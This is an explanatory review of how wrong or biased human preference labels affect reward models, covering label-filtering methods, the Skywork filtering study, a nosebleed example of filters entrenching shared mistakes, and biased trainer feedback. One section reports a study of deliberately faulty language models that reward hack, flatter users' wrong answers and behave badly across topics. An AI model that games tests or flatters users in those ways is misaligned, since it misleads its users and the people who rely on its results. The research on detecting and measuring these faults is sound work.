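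*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of wrong label using HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters score each comparison from -3 (the first answer is much worse) to 3 (it is much better). The paper's reward model learns to score answers and also learns thresholds, such as how far ahead an answer must be before raters call it "much better".

The researchers corrupted between a quarter and all of the training labels. In the *random* condition, they replaced a label with any of the seven levels, chosen with equal probability. In the *systematic shift* condition, they moved it by one level. They then tested each reward model on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, where guessing would get 50% right. The last column of the table is calculated from the experimental design and covers comparisons that originally had a winner.

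| Share of labels corrupted | Accuracy after shifts | Accuracy after random replacement | Labels that random replacement puts on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| **25%** | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| **50%** | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| **75%** | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| **100%** | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

Results in the random condition roughly match the flip-rate argument's prediction. Replacing half of the labels at random reverses only about a fifth of the preferences, because many replacements happen to give the correct preference, and the model still learns a good deal. When every label is random, as many preferences are right as wrong, and accuracy drops almost to chance.

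The label shifts in the experiment had no consistent direction, so their seeming to do no harm is weak evidence about systematic errors. Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. The researchers moved the score of each corrupted label up or down with equal probability, so a score of 1 became 0 or 2, and a score of -1 became -2 or 0. No preference changed sides, and the shifts cancelled out on average, except at the ends of the scale, where they made extreme scores slightly milder.

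By the definitions used here, this is random error in the *strength* of a preference. It resembles the error of a rater who knows which answer is better but can't decide between "better" and "much better". The result is therefore not evidence about biased raters, such as one who always moves her score two levels towards the longer answer. That rater would turn a slight preference for a short answer into a slight preference for a long one.

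The thresholds in the tested model couldn't have corrected for such a rater. They were symmetric, so the first and second answers needed the same lead to be called "better". A version with independent thresholds could adjust for raters who favour whichever answer comes first, but not for raters who favour longer answers, because the same thresholds apply whichever answer is longer.

### Giving suspicious labels their own allowance

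Some methods try to find individual wrong labels instead of assuming a common rate. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced one called R3M, which treats wrong labels as rare outliers. It can be written by adding a separate number d to the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison, where A is the answer that the label names as the winner:

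P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B) + d)))

A large d lets the model fit a label for A without giving A a higher score. If d were unrestricted, the model could fit every label this way and learn nothing, so training adds a penalty of λ for each unit of d. This l1 penalty leaves most d values at exactly zero. A label gets a non-zero d only if the model gives it a probability below 1 - λ, so the engineer can treat labels with a non-zero d as suspected errors.

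The penalty also limits how strongly any label can change the scores. The next table compares the gradient with respect to the scores under three losses, with e = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 as examples.

| Model's current view of the label | Standard loss | Flip-rate loss | Outlier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled winner 3 points ahead** | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| **Scores equal** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
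| **Labelled winner 3 points behind** | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| **Labelled winner 5 points behind** | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The flip-rate loss gives almost no weight to a label with very low probability under the model, while R3M's outlier terms only cap the label's influence. A correct label that contradicts an early, poorly trained model is therefore more likely to change that model's scores with R3M.

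Bukharin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, R3M finds the true reward and identifies the outliers as the dataset grows. One of the conditions is that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, so the proof doesn't cover raters who are wrong at a constant rate, such as a tenth of the time. In experiments on robot control and text generation, R3M made the learned reward more robust to several kinds of artificial errors. R3M can also be combined with DPO.

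### What a flag means

An engineer can also keep the loss unchanged and search the data for labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. She typically splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. She repeats this until every label has a prediction, then flags the labels that differ from a confident prediction. Cleanlab, an open-source program, automates this kind of check.

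Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five well-known datasets. They present the share of labels it flagged as an estimate of the share that are wrong.

| Dataset | Who made the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **PKU-SafeRLHF** | People and language models | 1.4% |
| **HelpSteer** | People | 3.6% |
| **UltraFeedback** | A language model | 6.1% |
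| **HH-RLHF** | People | 39.0% |
| **SHP** | People | 47.8% |

In HH-RLHF, 125,334 of 321,600 labels were flagged. A flag means only that a label disagrees with a model's prediction. The model may be wrong, or the comparison may be so close that either label is reasonable. If raters split 61 to 39 on every comparison, a perfect model that always predicted the majority choice would disagree with 39% of the labels, about the share flagged in HH-RLHF, even though none of them was a mistake. Requiring confident disagreement doesn't fully solve this, because Cleanlab measures confidence relative to the model's own average, so a model that is unsure about everything can still produce many flags.

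The format of the data may explain much of the difference between the datasets. Pan and colleagues train models that judge one answer at a time. For the three datasets with few flags, they use ratings of single answers, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. HH-RLHF records only which of two answers a rater chose. Its training set contains 160,800 comparisons, exactly half the number of labels in the paper's count, which suggests that the researchers split each comparison into a "good" answer and a "bad" one. If so, when a rater correctly picked the better of two poor answers, that answer was labelled "good", and an accurate model would label it "bad". SHP also consists of comparisons, and its 47.8% is close to the 50% expected by chance.

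A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove the labels are good either. A language model made the labels in UltraFeedback, and if it consistently favoured long answers, another model could learn to predict that preference and would be unlikely to flag it.

### Leaving out the labels that fit worst

Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, discards doubtful labels during training. It uses *optimal transport*, a branch of mathematics that finds the cheapest way to match one collection of things to another. In each round of training, it works as follows:

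1. A fixed language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
2. The reward model predicts a score for each answer.
3. The program calculates the cost of matching each label to each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two texts plus the mismatch between the label and the predicted score.
4. It finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share κ of the labels, and leaves the rest unmatched.
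5. The reward model learns only from the matched labels.

For example, suppose five answers are nearly identical, raters labelled four of them "good" and one "bad", and the reward model predicts "good" for all five. With κ at 0.8, the optimal plan matches the four "good" labels and drops the "bad" one. This helps if the "bad" label is a mistake, but if the four "good" labels are wrong and the model has learned from them, the plan drops the only correct label.

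The researchers set κ to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate. So the 39% figure for HH-RLHF came from Cleanlab, not optimal transport, and the paper doesn't test SelectiveRM on that dataset. Setting κ the same way for HH-RLHF would mean discarding about 125,000 labels without knowing how many were wrong.

Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on the three datasets with few flags. They turned the ratings into "good" and "bad" labels, flipped 20% of the training labels, and left the test labels unchanged. SelectiveRM reduced the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 other methods came close, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Most of the benefit came from leaving labels out, and SelectiveRM did best when the share of labels it kept was close to the share that hadn't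 been flipped.

The paper criticises earlier methods for assuming that error rates are uniform, since people make more mistakes on complex or ambiguous prompts. But it describes its own artificial errors only by two probabilities, one for flipping a "good" label and one for flipping a "bad" label. Such errors don't depend on what an answer contains, so the tests show only that the method can find randomly flipped labels and leave open whether it can find a bias.

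The theory has a similar gap. Pan and colleagues prove that the reward model's error on the kept labels is at most the matching cost plus a term for the wrong labels that remain. They argue that few will remain because wrong labels stand out from their neighbours, but they don't prove this. They acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones, and that this may not hold when errors are systematic.

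### Keeping or flipping labels by agreement

The best evidence that a filter can reduce bias comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference comparisons from public sources and selected 26 million of them in two stages to train a family of reward models.

In the first stage, annotators checked a relatively small set of comparisons, fewer than 500,000, to produce the *gold* labels. Language models labelled further comparisons after seeing similar human-checked examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels, tested it on the gold labels, and looked for new comparisons similar to those it got wrong. They repeated this process eight times to focus labelling on the reward model's weak spots.

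The second stage covered tens of millions of comparisons and involved no new human labels. The researchers used two reward models to filter the existing labels. One was the best model from the first stage, and the other was a *gold model*, which they trained only on labels that people had verified. They tried two rules:

- Keep a label if the best model gives it a probability above one half, and otherwise ask language models to decide, again with human-checked examples in front of them.
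- Keep a label only if the gold model agrees with it and so does either the best model or the language models.

They also tried reversing the discarded labels and adding them back to the training data. This is riskier than leaving them out, because when the filter discards a correct label, reversing it adds a false example instead of only losing a correct one.

Liu and colleagues asked people to judge random samples of kept and flipped labels to see whether the filter was spreading the models' own biases. They repeated the test with filters based on two of Skywork's earlier reward models.

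| Models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Two earlier models together** | 71% | 60% |
| **Best first-stage model** | 78% | 79% |
| **Gold model** | 84% | 88% |
| **Best and gold models together** | 86% | 92% |

People rejected 40% of the flips with the earlier models and 8% with the new pair. The gold model alone accounted for most of the gain. Agreement between models doesn't explain it, since the two earlier models together did no better than the larger one alone, which scored 72% and 61%. Those two models came from the same team, so they may have shared many errors.

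Liu and colleagues conclude that their filter reduces systematic errors instead of amplifying them. The size of the difference supports this conclusion, but they don't report who judged the samples or how many comparisons those judges made. The whole project used fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of whom were authors. If the same people, or others following the same guidelines, judged the samples, then the 92% partly measures how well the gold model learned the team's standards. An error shared by the whole team would appear in both the gold labels and the check, so it would count as agreement.

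The filter also had few human mistakes to correct. The researchers put all comparisons with original human labels into the first stage, so the labels they filtered in the second stage came from other sources, mainly language models. The check therefore shows that verified human judgements can expose errors made by machines, but not that a filter can expose errors made by people.

### What the human labels added

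In a further experiment, the researchers removed human guidance from the filter by letting the best reward model and language models select the data, without showing the language models any human-checked examples. They compared the resulting reward models by their average score on standard tests.

| Data used after eight rounds | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept labels only** | 79.0 | 74.2 |
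| **Kept and flipped labels** | 83.0 | 74.5 |

Unfiltered data gave a score of 72.2, so the filter without human guidance helped a little. Flipping labels added four points when people had guided the selection. Without that guidance, it added almost nothing, and it lowered the score in seven of the nine measurements.

In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by just 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points. The gain reached 3.2 points under the full procedure, which required annotators to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code to see whether it worked. Much of the gold labels' value thus seems to come from an outside standard, which the annotators applied to a small part of the data and the gold model extended to the rest.

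The same tools make the human gold labels partly dependent on language models. Annotators could consult chatbots as long as they made the final decision themselves. For many factual questions, a language model had already marked each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. When people judged the gold comparisons again without such tools, they matched the gold labels on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones. Language models that saw similar human-checked examples matched them on 93% and 84%. These models may have been better at checking facts, or they may have shared some errors with the chatbots that helped make the gold labels.

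Annotators also gave priority to objective and uncontroversial comparisons, and discarded those where they couldn't tell which answer was better. The team classified about three quarters of all the comparisons as objective. The paper doesn't report the agreement on kept and flipped labels separately for subjective questions, where a team's shared tastes would be hardest to distinguish from a correct answer.

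RM-Bench, a test built by another research group, gives better evidence about one bias. It measures whether a reward model can recognise the better answer when the worse one has a more impressive style. Skywork's earlier model with 8 billion parameters was right on 49.3% of these hard cases, no better than chance. The new model, built on the same base, was right on 86.5%. The Skywork team didn't write the test's labels, so this improvement can't come from judges who share the team's standards. But it reflects the whole process, including new data and the annotators' work, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much of it came from the agreement filter.

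## Whether a consistent mistake passes a consistency filter

Skywork's filter caught many errors because people had carefully verified the labels behind it. A filter without such help may protect a mistake instead, according to a simple argument:

1. A filter has to compare feedback with something. Without outside evidence, that can only be other feedback or a model fitted to it.
2. A mistaken trainer agrees with her own earlier answers.
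3. A model fitted to her answers agrees with them too.
4. The filter therefore keeps her mistake and removes the feedback that would correct it.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each of them can fail.

### How filtering can make a mistake unanimous

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with one label for each pair. In 100 pairs, one answer correctly tells a person with a nosebleed to lean forward, and the other gives the common but mistaken advice to tilt the head back. Raters choose the wrong answer in 80 of these pairs. In the other 900 pairs, which cover many subjects, they make 90 random errors.

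An engineer fits a model to all the labels and drops every label to which the model gives a probability below 50%. If the model has learned the main patterns in the data, it predicts the right answer for the 900 pairs and "tilt back" for the nosebleeds, so the engineer drops the 90 random errors and the 20 correct labels about nosebleeds.

| | Wrong labels on nosebleeds | Wrong labels elsewhere | Overall error rate |
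|---|---|---|---|
| **Before filtering** | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 17% |
| **After dropping flagged labels** | 80 of 80 | 0 of 810 | 9% |
| **After reversing flagged labels** | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% |

The filter has raised the error rate on nosebleeds from 80% to 100%. Splitting the data into parts and predicting each part from the others would not prevent this, because every part contains the misconception. The engineer would still have good reason to think the filter had worked, since the overall error rate has nearly halved, 82% of the flagged labels were wrong, and a second round would find nothing more to remove.

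The 20 correct labels were a minority, but they limited how much higher the reward model could score the wrong answer. With 80 labels against 20, a reward model that fits the data scores "tilt back" 1.4 points higher. With 80 against none, a larger gap always fits the labels better, so training keeps widening it. Suppose the original language model gives the right advice 90% of the time, and the penalty for moving away from that model has a strength of 1. If training reaches its optimum, the chatbot gives the right advice 69% of the time with a gap of 1.4 points, and 14% of the time with a gap of 4 points.

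The outcome depends on which answer has the majority on that topic and on the filter's threshold. If only 40 of the 100 nosebleed labels were wrong, the same filter would remove all 40. A filter that dropped only labels with a probability below 25% would still remove the 20 correct labels when the other 80 are wrong, but it would remove none from a 60-40 split.

### What labels alone can reveal

The first premise has formal support. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study data in which some items are mislabeled more often than others. They conclude that learning from such labels is impossible without some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. For any method, there is a case where its error is at least proportional to the average share of wrong labels.

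In the nosebleed example, the same 1,000 labels could come from a world in which tilting the head back is right and 20 raters got it wrong. A method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. The symmetry between C and 1 - C creates the same problem for a single trainer.

Collecting several labels for each item helps with some errors. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) calculates how many labels an item needs before a certain statistical model can recover the true one, which is at least three for a choice between two answers. Most datasets have fewer, so the paper's method also uses labels from similar items. This can expose a slip on an easy item, but the items most similar to a nosebleed comparison are other nosebleed comparisons, where most of the labels contain the same mistake.

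Methods that work without clean labels have to assume something about how errors arise, commonly that agreement indicates correctness. For example, *Centrality and Consistency* (2022) handles mislabelled images using a network with two classifiers, and treats a difficult label as more likely to be correct the more closely the two agree. Two classifiers trained on the nosebleed labels could easily agree on the wrong answer.

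Adding more classifiers doesn't necessarily solve this. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, filtered five datasets with groups of different learning algorithms. They compared a majority vote with a consensus rule, which discards a label only if every classifier rejects it. Filtering significantly improved accuracy when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. The majority rule caught more bad labels than the consensus rule but also discarded more good ones.

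In the nosebleed example, both rules would discard the 20 correct labels if every classifier had learned the misconception. The consensus rule would keep them if even one classifier had not. The overall error rate of 17% is well below 30%, but that doesn't help much on a topic where 80% of the labels are wrong.

### Whether a fitted model learns the mistake

The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because a model doesn't always learn what its training labels imply. To learn the misconception, it has to learn a separate pattern for nosebleeds. A very simple model might learn only general rules from the other 900 comparisons. If those rules favoured the correct advice, the model would flag the 80 wrong labels and keep the 20 right ones. But it would also flag correct labels on genuine exceptions to its rules, so an engineer can't make a filter safe just by making the model simpler.

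Engineers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, including first-aid advice. This background knowledge is a kind of outside standard, and it might outweigh 80 wrong labels, especially if the engineer trains the reward model only briefly. It would help less if the misconception were also common in that text.

Evidence from classification research is mixed. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that methods that select examples which appear correctly labeled generally work well, even when labeling errors depend on an item's content. But it also cites evidence that these methods can do considerably worse on such errors than on evenly spread errors, because the model confuses true labels with false ones.

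*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) built test datasets with realistic mistakes by taking wrong labels from disagreements between human annotators. Its models were robust to artificial noise but not to these human errors. Human mistakes are related to the text being labelled, so a model can learn to reproduce them. Experiments that flip labels at random therefore tend to make a filter look safer than it is.

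### When a mistake clashes with other feedback

The second premise can also fail, because a trainer who always gives the same answer to the same question may still contradict herself across different questions. An honest mistake usually comes from a belief, and a belief affects more than one answer. For example, if the learner assumes that the fearful trainer cares only about distance, her choices beside holes contradict her choices in open fields, which is a sign that something is wrong.

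An honest but mistaken trainer will answer related questions sincerely and may change her mind when someone shows her the evidence. A person who corrupts feedback on purpose can make all the answers fit together, so engineers cannot count on contradictions between answers to expose deliberate corruption.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that could detect when a person's behaviour didn't fit any of its hypotheses about what the person cared about. The robot arm learned these preferences while carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. In one set of tests, its hypotheses covered three goals and combinations of them: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. If the person cared about something else, such as not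 spilling coffee on herself, all of the robot's hypotheses would be wrong.

A standard method would choose the least bad hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues' method also estimates *situational confidence*, β, which reflects how well a hypothesis explains the person's behaviour. If the person has the goals θ, the probability that she makes the movement x is

P(x) ∝ exp(-β × cost of x under θ)

For example, suppose she picks the one of two movements that costs 1 point more under θ. If β is 3, the formula gives her choice a probability of 5%. If β is 0.1, it gives 48%, so the low value explains her choice much better. When her movement has a high cost under every hypothesis, the robot will estimate a low β for all of them. A low β means the learner infers almost nothing from the input, as in Horter and colleagues' more recent method for chatbot feedback. The robot can then ignore the input or stop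 and ask what she wants.

Horter and colleagues' method needs a language model to spot signs of bias, whereas the robot relies only on how well the person's behaviour fits the robot's hypotheses.

The method worked as intended in the first test, in which 12 people guided the arm by hand. When their goal was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When the goal was to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's hypotheses covered, the robot had low confidence in all of them.

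In a separate study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved, and the robot updated its goals immediately. To estimate β quickly, the robot compared each push with the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features it modeled. If a robot models only height, for example, it interprets a mostly sideways push as an inefficient way to lower the cup, which suggests that the person is trying to change something else.

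Some tasks involved corrections that the robot could not represent. For example, a robot whose model included only height could misinterpret a push to level a tilted cup as a request to change the cup's height. In these tasks, the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when it estimated β than when it used a fixed value. Participants also reported less unintended learning. When the robot could represent the correction, the two methods did about equally well.

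A wrong hypothesis can still fit well. In one demonstration test, people again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but they started from a different position. Some of their movements also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred from these, with high confidence, that the person was protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues describe this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their work, and say it gets worse as the robot's set of hypotheses becomes more flexible, because some hypothesis may always explain the input.

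The fearful trainer poses the same problem, because a penalty for tiles beside holes explains all her choices but is still the wrong reward. Bobu and colleagues recommend more varied data. If the trainer also judged routes beside holes on ground she trusted, she would choose the shortcuts, and the penalty would no longer explain all her choices.

Even when the robot detects that a person's feedback clashes with its hypotheses, it can't tell which is wrong. In these experiments, the people knew what they wanted and the robot's hypotheses were incomplete. A robot that ignores whatever it can't explain may ignore a correct person. The nosebleed filter does the same when it drops the 20 labels that don't fit its model.

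### When a mistake changes with the wording

A trainer may also contradict herself when someone rewords a question, as some PluriHarms raters did with the two reactor requests. A filter that keeps only verdicts unchanged by the rewording would remove some of these mistakes.

A filter that rewords questions can catch mistakes caused by how a question is presented, but not those of a rater who believes that people with nosebleeds should tilt their heads back, since she will give the same advice however the question is worded. The filter is therefore most likely to keep the mistaken beliefs that people hold most firmly.

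### Language models trained to agree with themselves

Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested a similar idea on language models in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They studied consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers across different samples, wordings or formats. The experiments looked at whether a model agrees with itself and involved no human trainers, so they apply to mistaken trainers only by analogy.

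The researchers deliberately created 108 faulty models from seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking*: the model cheats on tasks, for example by writing code that passes the known tests without solving the problem.
- *Emergent misalignment*: after training on risky financial advice, the model behaves badly on unrelated subjects too.
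- *Spurious correlation*: the model treats any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review is positive.
- *Sycophancy*: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. The researchers produced this fault with about 20 examples in which the user was right, and the models learned to agree with users who were wrong as well.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five of them, the faulty model wrote new answers and the researchers trained it on the results. *Self-confidence* keeps the most probable of three answers. *Diverse decoding* generates three answers in different ways and uses a separate ranking model to choose one. *Multi-view* keeps an answer only if it matches one the model gives in another format. *Self-refinement* has the model revise a draft, and *self-rewarding* has it put a score before its own answer.

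The other two methods, BCT and ACT, train a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. BCT compares the model's outputs, and ACT compares its internal activity. Multi-view is the closest of the seven to a consistency filter because it drops answers that fail an agreement test.

The table gives the average rate of each fault before consistency training and the average change in percentage points. The last column covers runs of all seven methods, including 10 runs per fault on models with 70 billion parameters.

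| Fault | Rate before | Change, five answer-writing methods | Change, ACT | Change, BCT | Runs in which the fault shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | 76.1% | -9.1 | -55.2 | -48.5 | 63% |
| **Emergent misalignment** | 18.0% | -1.8 | -17.2 | -17.5 | 72% |
| **Spurious correlation** | 40.3% | -0.3 | +9.5 | -13.2 | 50% |
| **Sycophancy** | 77.6% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | 25% |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually shrank, while sycophancy usually grew. Individual runs varied widely around the averages. Sycophancy shrank in 25% of runs, but it did not necessarily grow in the rest, because some may not have changed. Some models probably agreed with nearly every wrong answer from the start, so they had little room to get worse.

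The large improvements from ACT and BCT may have come with a loss of general ability. One of the paper's tables shows that models trained with these methods averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing gets 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that has lost general ability may cheat less simply because it does everything less well.

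Africa and Mani suggest that the difference between faults comes from how stable they are. A sycophantic model can follow the same simple strategy everywhere by agreeing with the user. Reward hacking takes a different form in each task, so pressure to be consistent may disrupt it. They found that the answers of two models of different sizes differed from each other far more on the reward-hacking prompts than on the sycophancy prompts. This is only indirect evidence of stability, because it compares two models with each other rather than one model with itself under different wordings.

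The starting model also matters. Earlier researchers found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, which usually gave sound answers when the prompt had no misleading cue. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so training them to match those answers could reinforce the sycophancy. A consistency filter has the same weakness when it compares new feedback with feedback that is already wrong.

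### When choosing the best-scoring answer makes a fault worse

Africa and Mani also prove when selection alone will increase a fault. Suppose a program draws k answers to one prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. Let

η(s) = probability that an answer with score s is faulty

If η rises with the score, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and a larger k never reduces that risk. Selection reduces the risk if η falls with the score and makes no difference if η is flat.

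Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are faulty. A random answer is faulty 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers is faulty 57.5% of the time, because at least one of the three has a high score in seven cases out of eight. With more candidates, the figure approaches 60%.

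An engineer could use a version of this test on a filter, but would have to check each topic separately. In the nosebleed example, a label's score is the probability the fitted model gives it. Across the whole dataset, 9% of the high-scoring labels are wrong, compared with 82% of the low-scoring ones, so the filter looks safe. But on nosebleeds alone, all the high-scoring labels are wrong and all the low-scoring ones are right.

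Africa and Mani's experiments suggest that selection was not the main cause of most of the changes. The curves for η were mostly flat, varying by less than 10 percentage points. In a test on reward hacking, three methods reduced it by 15 to 22 points when the model wrote only one answer per prompt, so there was nothing to select from. Choosing the best of 16 answers reduced it by only 7 to 10 points. They think the main cause was a shift in the kind of text the model learned from, since its own generated answers differ from its earlier training data and normal output.

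They also report a test that replaced some of the model's answers with those of other models. The paper gives an average fall of 39 points from a starting rate of 22.8%, which is impossible. Elsewhere it gives a rate of about 76% for a similar model, so the 22.8% may be the error.

Selection may have played a larger part in the sycophancy results. As a control, the researchers trained models on a single answer to each prompt, generated by always taking the most likely next word, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, similar to the drop under several consistency methods. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas it grew by 4.2 to 7.8 points under four of the five answer-writing methods. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection contribute to the growth of sycophancy.

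The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. In direct comparisons with the control, only multi-view produced a statistically significant difference. The control also generated its answers without randomness, while most of the other methods used some. The two methods with the largest increases, self-refinement and self-rewarding, revise or score answers rather than choose between them, which may reinforce a fault in some other way.

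In two further tests, the result depended heavily on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five answer-writing methods increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version but had almost no effect on the version already trained to follow instructions. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking grew in all 10 runs, by an average of 23 points, although it had usually shrunk in smaller models. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may cheat more coherently. This finding is tentative because it rests on only 10 runs, but it is a reason not to assume that a filter tested on a small model will be safe on a large one.

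### Evidence from outside the feedback

A consistency filter can catch a trainer's consistent mistake if it compares the feedback with a standard that the trainer did not produce. That standard has to cover the topic where the mistake occurs, and it must not contain the same mistake.

A second model sometimes meets both conditions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies questions on which a language model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Methods that used only that model's outputs or internal activity detected these errors poorly. But Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The researchers therefore trained an error detector on the second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answers, which improved detection considerably.

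Raters who learned the same first-aid myth may overlap much more than two language models do. Using a separate model also doesn't guarantee better judgement. In another test, Africa and Mani used a Skywork reward model to choose among the faulty models' answers. Sycophancy still fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was just 1.5 points.

Verified examples are a more direct solution. If the engineer checked 50 of the 1,000 labels at random against reliable sources, she would expect about five to concern nosebleeds and four of those to be wrong, which would be enough to make her suspicious. But if nosebleeds made up only 1% of the data, she would have a 61% chance of seeing none, so random checks are better at finding common mistakes than rare ones.

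A systematic error can be easier to trace once someone has noticed it, because it is regular. In CoNLL, a collection of text with names marked, annotators often labeled sports teams as places. For *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022), researchers took a corrected version, put this mistake back into some of the football reports, and added random errors elsewhere. They then estimated which training labels had contributed most to a model's mistakes on a small separate set of examples. They found that this approach can efficiently locate the labels behind a specific kind of error. It requires the separate set to be labeled correctly, because if teams were marked as places there too, the model's mistakes would be counted as correct.

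The engineer in the nosebleed example can also look for the mistake among the labels that her filter flags for removal. The filter flags only 110 of the 1,000 labels, and 20 of those concern nosebleeds. If she groups the flagged labels by topic and checks a few from each group against a reliable source, she will find that the filter is wrong about nosebleeds in time to restore the correct labels.

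## What too much negative feedback does to the learned reward

Unlike the fearful trainer, who condemns one kind of move, another trainer might mark every action slightly lower than it deserves, by the same amount. She still ranks the actions correctly and never contradicts herself, so a consistency filter has no basis for discarding her feedback. Her harshness may do no harm, or it may make failure look better than success, depending on how the learner uses her feedback.

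### A constant added to every step

Suppose a learner treats feedback as reward and looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Its *discount factor*, γ, makes a reward k steps away count γ^k times as much as an immediate one. If the trainer adds the same amount c to her feedback on every step, an attempt that lasts T steps gains

c + cγ + cγ² + ... + cγ^(T-1) = c(1 - γ^T)/(1 - γ)

Without discounting (γ = 1), the gain is cT, so its size grows with the length of the attempt. A negative c therefore favours short attempts and a positive c favours long ones, whatever the learner achieves in them.

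For example, suppose a goal worth 10 points is five steps away, a pit that subtracts 2 points is one step away, and reaching either ends the attempt. Without discounting, going to the goal earns a total of 10 + 5c and going to the pit earns -2 + c, where c is the reward added at each step.

| Added to every step (c) | Total for the goal | Total for the pit |
|---|---|---|
| **+1** | 15 | -1 |
| **0** | 10 | -2 |
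| **-2** | 0 | -4 |
| **-3** | -5 | -5 |
| **-4** | -10 | -6 |

When c is below -3, the learner chooses the pit because falling in immediately avoids four more steps of negative feedback. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about -2.8.

When c is +1, the learner does best by walking in circles rather than entering the goal or the pit. It can collect a point on every step indefinitely, so its total eventually exceeds 15.

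Both problems arise because the learner can change how long the attempt lasts. Suppose instead that the goal and the pit both send it back to the start and the task continues. Repeatedly walking to the goal then earns an average of 2 + c points per step, and repeatedly falling into the pit earns -2 + c, so the goal is 4 points per step better for any c. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this a *continuing* task. In an *episodic* task, the attempt ends and the reward stops.

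A learner with γ = 0, such as TAMER, is also safe because it compares only the immediate rewards of its possible actions, and c changes all of them equally. But it ignores later rewards, so if a goal is five steps away, the trainer has to guide it there one step at a time.

### People usually praise more than they blame

Feedback in early studies tended to be positive. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards between -1 and 1. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly, so its progress doesn't explain the imbalance.

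The researchers suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or stopped using blame because it produced no visible reaction. Fifteen people also rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot what to pick up next rather than to praise a past action.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 people who had trained learners to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more praise than blame, and the exception gave equal amounts. The eight Tetris trainers whose learners couldn't clear even ten lines in a game still gave more praise than blame.

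The researchers then tested how this praise would affect learners that weigh future reward. They took reward models fitted to the feedback of the 19 car trainers and gave them to learners with different discount factors (γ). Learners with low values of γ performed best. With γ = 1, the learners failed to reach the hilltop within 400 steps, the worst possible score, under all 19 models. With γ = 0.99, they failed under 18. The failing learners generally collected more predicted praise than the successful ones. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing learners and saw each repeat roughly the same loop.

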